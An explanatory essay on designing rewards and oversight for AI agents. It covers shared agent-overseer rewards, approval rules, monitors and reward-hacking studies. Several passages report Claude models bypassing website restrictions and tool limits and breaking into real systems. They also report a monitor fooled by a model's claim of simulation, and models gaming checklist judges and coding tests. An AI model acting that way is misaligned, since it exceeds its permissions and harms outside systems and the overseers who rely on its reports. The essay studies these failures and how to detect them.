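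The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati use

reward = −λ for an unsafe action − a cost for asking − a cost for overseeing

When both players have the same reward, a change can't help one and harm the other. The hard part is then writing a reward that captures what the human wants, including which actions are unsafe in each situation.

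In a small grid-world experiment, λ was 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Doing both was therefore worthwhile when it prevented an unsafe action with more than a 0.4 percent chance of happening. The original agent's route ran through lava added after its training. The simulated human knew only how to avoid lava and replaced bad moves with random safe ones. After training, the pair avoided the lava completely and still reached the goal, with the agent asking on about 28 percent of steps.

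The shared reward doesn't guarantee this outcome. If the human trusts everything, asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and changes nothing, so the agent does better by acting. A reviewer who approves every request without reading it gives an agent the same reason to stop asking. If the agent never asks, the human does better by not overseeing. Neither can then improve by changing alone, even when the action is dangerous. Overman and Bayati prove that there is a safe combination of policies with as little oversight as possible, and that neither side gains by switching to another safe policy. But learning can settle on the combination in which nobody checks.

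### The test with tool-using agents

Overman and Bayati also tested the game on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which assistants use tools such as email, payments and smart locks. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't give an amount or say whether to buy or sell. They fine-tuned two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the shared reward, one to act as the agent and the other as the human, and held back 30 scenarios for testing.

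| Averages over ten training runs | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

This separation is much sharper than in the question-asking experiments, but the task was also much simpler. The researchers had converted each scenario into a diagram of 7 to 10 situations, with the chance and severity of harm already set. For each situation, the model read a description and answered with one word. It didn't have to carry out the work or discover the missing details along the way.

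The overseer was also unrealistic. It was a language model trained alongside the agent, and whenever it oversaw a request, the next step was safe. Like the simulated users in the question-asking experiments, it never tired. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate requests and oversight under a shared reward. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

### A price for risk or a fixed rule

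The shared reward penalizes unsafe actions, but a large enough expected gain can outweigh the penalty. A designer could instead require approval for certain actions, whatever the agent expects to gain from them.

Unlike a fixed rule, a penalty can reflect degrees of risk. A rule that requires approval above $500 treats a $501 refund to a regular customer the same as a $50,000 refund to a stranger. Rules also generate requests regardless of how much attention the reviewer can give them, so a long list of mandatory approvals can tire reviewers until their approval is meaningless. A high enough penalty can also have the same effect as a prohibition. Overman and Bayati prove that, under a mild additional condition, a large enough penalty weight λ leads to the same solution as treating safety as a hard constraint.

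That result applies to the best policy, but a trained agent may misjudge the risk. With λ at 50, an agent that estimates a 0.1 percent chance of harm expects to lose 0.05 by acting, less than the 0.2 for asking and overseeing. If the true chance is 10 percent, acting loses 5 on average. Raising λ to 100 wouldn't change this agent's choice. Under GRPO, group normalisation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. A rule in the surrounding software avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate.

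Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes such a rule. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human, regardless of how much task reward is at stake.

But such a rule is only as reliable as its detector. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its safeguards on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterward, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

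The stronger case is for a short list of fixed rules covering actions that are irreversible and easy to recognise, with penalties in the reward for everything else. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need human judgment. Automated checks can handle the rest, and related actions can go to the reviewer in one batch.

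### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

A fixed rule can also fail because the agent finds a way around it. Suppose a website blocks an agent from data it needs, and a workaround has a 60 percent chance of success. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, trying the workaround earns 0.6 on average and stopping to ask earns nothing. A stricter restriction lowers the chance of success but gives the agent no reason to stop.

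Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real cases of this kind. Claude reached data that a website had restricted with a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool. It also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

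These failures are good evidence that Claude sometimes doesn't escalate when it should. A person could have supplied the token, decided whether to pay the fee, or refused permission to submit the form. But the collection doesn't show how often Claude does stop and ask, because it includes only failures.

These descriptions also don't identify reward as the cause. The agent may have learned to value completion over stopping, but it could also behave this way because its instructions don't specify whom to ask, or because its software gives it no way to reach anyone. One of the earlier cybersecurity incidents suggests the last possibility. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

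In another of those incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, and it almost never questioned this. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so it could use information about permission even though it didn't seek it out.

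Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the most worrying habit in these incidents, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, but found no single root cause. The habit appeared in some reinforcement-learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly teaching it. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment made it rarer. These findings concern a different behaviour in more severe incidents, so they don't settle whether reward taught Claude to get around the restrictions in the October cases.

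## How designers choose, test and revise the weights

A designer can calculate what an ideal agent would do under a given reward, but a trained agent may behave differently because of group normalisation, a weak judge or a shortcut nobody foresaw. Designers therefore need both calculations and repeated training runs to choose the weights.

### Exchange rates in plain units

A shop's managers can say how much staff time they would give up to avoid a wrong refund, even if they can't easily say whether it should score −3 or −5. Suppose they would give up 60 minutes, a handover takes a reviewer 12 minutes, and they consider an order lookup as bad as losing 45 seconds of staff time. If a right refund scores 1 and every 15 minutes lost subtracts 1, a wrong refund scores −3, a handover scores 0.2 and each lookup subtracts 0.05, as in the earlier refund examples.

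The designer should then ask the managers about the same trade-off in another way, such as whether they would prefer an agent that issues 100 refunds and gets 10 wrong, or one that hands over all 100. By the managers' own figures, the errors would lose 600 minutes and the handovers would lose 1,200. If they still prefer the handovers, at least one of their figures is off. A wrong refund must count for more than 120 minutes if the handover figure is right, and a handover must count for less than 6 minutes if the refund figure is right. Asking twice helps because a reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still make excessive risks worth taking, as the self-driving reward for crossing an intersection did.

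Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal, for example, its total shows how many steps it took. In the refund example, an average reward of 0.6 means that the shop loses 6 minutes per case. Bonuses that only help the agent learn, such as a temporary bonus for asking questions, obscure this meaning. Knox therefore suggests keeping them in a separate function and plotting the reward with and without them. If the total with bonuses rises while the total without them falls, the agent is collecting bonuses instead of doing its job.

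### What a single total hides

The refund reward gives these two agents the same total:

| Per 100 cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right refunds | 90 | 55 |
| Wrong refunds | 10 | 0 |
| Handovers | 0 | 45 |
| Lookups | 0 | 80 |
| Total reward | 60 | 60 |

Agent A never asks for help, and Agent B hands over almost half its cases. Both lose the shop 600 minutes, so if the exchange rates are right, the shop should have no preference. But if it handles 100 cases a day and its reviewer has only four hours, it can't use Agent B, whose handovers take nine hours. And if a wrong refund actually loses the shop 90 minutes, Agent A loses 900 minutes in total while Agent B still loses 600. The shop can work out both of these results from the separate counts but not from the total.

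Designers next train the agent at several settings, with more than one random seed each, and plot every objective separately. They should test settings that are close together as well as far apart, because results can change unevenly as a weight changes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, gives an example from supervised training, where a model learns to imitate recorded conversations. The team varied the weight on the parts that users had rejected. The average score on three coding benchmarks was 41.8 percent at a weight of 1, 44.4 at 0.8, 35.1 at 0.5 and 37.2 at 0. Testing only 1 and 0.5 would have missed the best setting.

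### Trial and error by people and by models

Most designers choose their rewards by trial and error, as the self-driving researchers did. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards in a small grid world, where an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They then ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. When they changed the learning rate or the discount on future rewards, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. Switching between four learning algorithms had a similar effect on a set of 107 rewards.

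They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave the agent a small reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants chose their numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and few considered how the rewards would add up over time.

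Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward, meaning they had discarded an earlier version that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose, since someone who tries several rewards will probably find that a different one does best under some algorithm. The grid-world rankings are stronger evidence, and they suggest that a designer who switches from GRPO to GDPO, or changes the number of rollouts per group, should test the weights again.

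Language models can now do some of this trial and error. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, GPT-5 writes several candidate rewards for a simulated robot, reviews videos of the robots trained on them, and revises the best one. On four humanoid tasks, this system had a success rate of 42 percent, compared with 52 percent for Eureka, an earlier system that uses only numerical results. But the robots from Lee and colleagues' system followed instructions better, scoring 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's. For example, a robot trained with Eureka's reward threw a package to a target when the instruction was to push it.

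The new system's robot also started with an unintended solution. By the second round it delivered the package every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso, and scored only 0.30 for following instructions. After analysing the video, GPT-5 added a gate, so that the robot earned the reward for moving the package only if both hands were touching it. The instruction score eventually rose to 0.68. The success rate alone would have given no reason to continue after the second round. However, the instruction scores come from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, so the two models may miss the same problems.

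The search needs many candidate rewards, and each requires its own training run, which would take a lot of compute for a large language-model agent. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the average reward their system generated failed, so they recommend running the whole search several times.

### Earning the easy components and neglecting the hard one

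A model can hack a reward even when the judge scores every component correctly, by satisfying the easy components and neglecting the hard ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical advice. Qwen3 models answered patients' questions, a judge model compared each answer with a checklist, and the reward was a weighted sum of the items satisfied. A reminder to drink water could add as much to the reward as a correct decision about how urgently the patient needs care, which takes far more clinical reasoning.

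The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage measures how well the answers satisfy checklists of this kind. Appropriateness is scored on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
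| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with disqualifying failures | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Under the weighted sum, answers grew to four times their original length. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Changing the weights didn't help. It helped more to group related items and award a group's points only if the answer satisfied every item in it. But points from different groups still add up, and even the best version scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Putting every item into one group isn't a complete solution either, because in about two thirds of GRPO's groups of sampled answers, every answer then got the same reward and the model learned nothing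 from them.

The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scoring them again. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An agent's designer can run the same test on a few hundred transcripts, for example by deleting a necessary check or adding a pointless one and rescoring the result.

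A model can also get credit for criteria it has not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models review the judge's decisions. Among the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied at each checkpoint, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. A common error by the judge was to accept an answer that met only one of two required conditions. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

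The better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three reviewers preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they followed the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's on 78 percent when they compared answers without it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists are at fault, because about 90 percent of their weight rewards including something and very little penalises errors or padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up the item scores. Its evidence is stronger, because it changed how the items combine without changing their wording. But that change recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so incomplete checklists may explain part of the rest. *RubricArmor* (2026) accordingly repairs checklists before training begins.

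### Why a fixed reward weakens as the model improves

These medical models wrote single answers, but *The Verification Horizon* reports similar trouble with coding agents and argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Tests, checklists and judges measure only part of what a user wants. A weak model raises its score mainly by doing the task better, but a stronger one can also find shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix for the bug it is supposed to solve. A reward can also become too easy to earn. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts of the same task, so it gets no signal from the tests when every rollout passes them.

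The Qwen team trained a coding model with and without a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network use and edits, and lowers the reward when the agent takes shortcuts. The table shows average results across three sets of real software bugs, and its last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of tasks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
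| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor had made the agent worse. The improvement in the first row may be somewhat overstated, because the team used the same monitor to train the agent and to measure the result. The agent may therefore have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. The team tries to prevent this by searching new transcripts for unfamiliar shortcuts after each stretch of training and adding them to the monitor's list.

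In this experiment, one reward failed and one repair worked. That doesn't prove the general claim, which depends on the reward being an imperfect measure. A program that checks mathematical proofs gives a model few ways to earn reward without a valid proof, though the problems can become too easy for the model.

The paper calls users the most faithful verifiers, because they know what they wanted. The team collected about 125,000 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and used a language model to label the engineers' reactions. After the opening requests, 76.6 percent of the reactions were neutral, 20 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. The labels also record whether a complaint was fair, since users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

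The team then trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It solved 59.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2 percent for a model that imitated all the conversations. On tasks it failed, a judge model scored it 34.5 percent higher for efficiency and 26.5 percent higher for communication, partly because it retried less and explained problems more clearly. Clear explanations matter for escalation because an agent that can't finish a task should at least tell the user why.

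But users can report only the failures they notice. If an agent skips a check and the code happens to work, nobody complains. The users were also experienced engineers, and a shop's customers may be less able to tell whether an agent's claim is true.

### Changing the trade-off after training

Retraining is slow, so designers have looked for ways to avoid committing to one set of weights. One is constrained training, in which designers set a budget and training adjusts the penalty λ to meet it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, use this method at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, to discourage customer service agents from resolving complaints with needless compensation. Their reward adds the customer's satisfaction to a score for each turn, then deducts λ for each costly action. To keep λ from oscillating, they adjust it using the accumulated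 overspend and the latest change as well as the current overspend. Changing the budget still requires more training.

Another option is to train a policy conditioned on the weights. For each task, the training program picks a set of weights, states them in the prompt and uses them to score every rollout in the group. After training, the shop can change the trade-off by editing the prompt. The low-effort and high-effort settings in CARE-PO are a simple version of this. Group normalisation can interfere, because it cancels out the penalty's size in some groups, and the model can't learn from those groups to tell a small penalty from a large one. The model may also fail to apply weights correctly when they fall outside the range used in training.

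Designers can also merge separately trained models, a method known as rewarded soups. They start from one model, train a copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters:

merged model = (1 − α) × model A + α × model B

Changing α requires no further training, but a merged model may not behave like a compromise between the two, so the designer has to test each value of α. Each copy also needs a sensible reward. An agent trained only to spend little would learn to do nothing, so it would be better to merge two agents trained on the full refund reward, one with a low price for staff time and one with a high price.

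A threshold set at deployment, as in TAPS, is the easiest to change.

| Method | What the shop can change after training | What it can't change without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights or budget | Nothing | The whole trade-off |
| Weights in the prompt | The trade-off, within the trained range | Which objectives count |
| Merged models | The mix of the trained models | Habits that all the models share |
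| Deployment threshold | How confident the agent must be to act | How the agent works before that decision |

If reviewers become scarce, a team with a reliable confidence estimate can lower the confidence threshold at which its agent acts. Changing that threshold won't stop the agent from rerunning its tests too often.

### Tests for each pair of failures

Each test of whether an agent asks for help at the right times needs two sets of tasks, one where it should ask and one where it should proceed alone. With only one set, an agent can pass by always asking or by never asking, depending on the set.

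| Pair of failures | Tasks that call for the action | Tasks that don't | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little or too much checking | Work with a planted error that one check would reveal | Correct work that has already passed the check | Errors caught and checks made |
| Too little or too much escalation | Tasks that lack a necessary fact or permission | The same tasks with nothing missing | Requests to a person |
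| Guessing or needless abstention | Questions the agent usually gets wrong | Questions it usually gets right | Share declined |
| Hopeless persistence or giving up early | Impossible tasks | Hard tasks that the agent can finish with enough effort | Spending before it stops, and success |

The results should stay separate for each set, since the two kinds of task are rarely equally common at work.

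Completion tests need to guard against agents that take shortcuts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents visible tests of each feature separately and withholds tests that combine the features as a real user would. An agent that does well only on the visible tests has probably written code for the tests instead of the specification. In long projects, most of Zeng and colleagues' tests also recheck features from earlier steps, which catches an agent that finishes new work by breaking old work.

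The judge needs testing too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from another family to score the same answers every 20 training steps. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger model marks as unmet. A rising share is a sign of reward hacking. Designers can test whether this kind of check works with the method in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The method adds a known bias to a judge, which makes it possible to tell when a model begins to exploit that bias and whether a detector identifies the exploitation.
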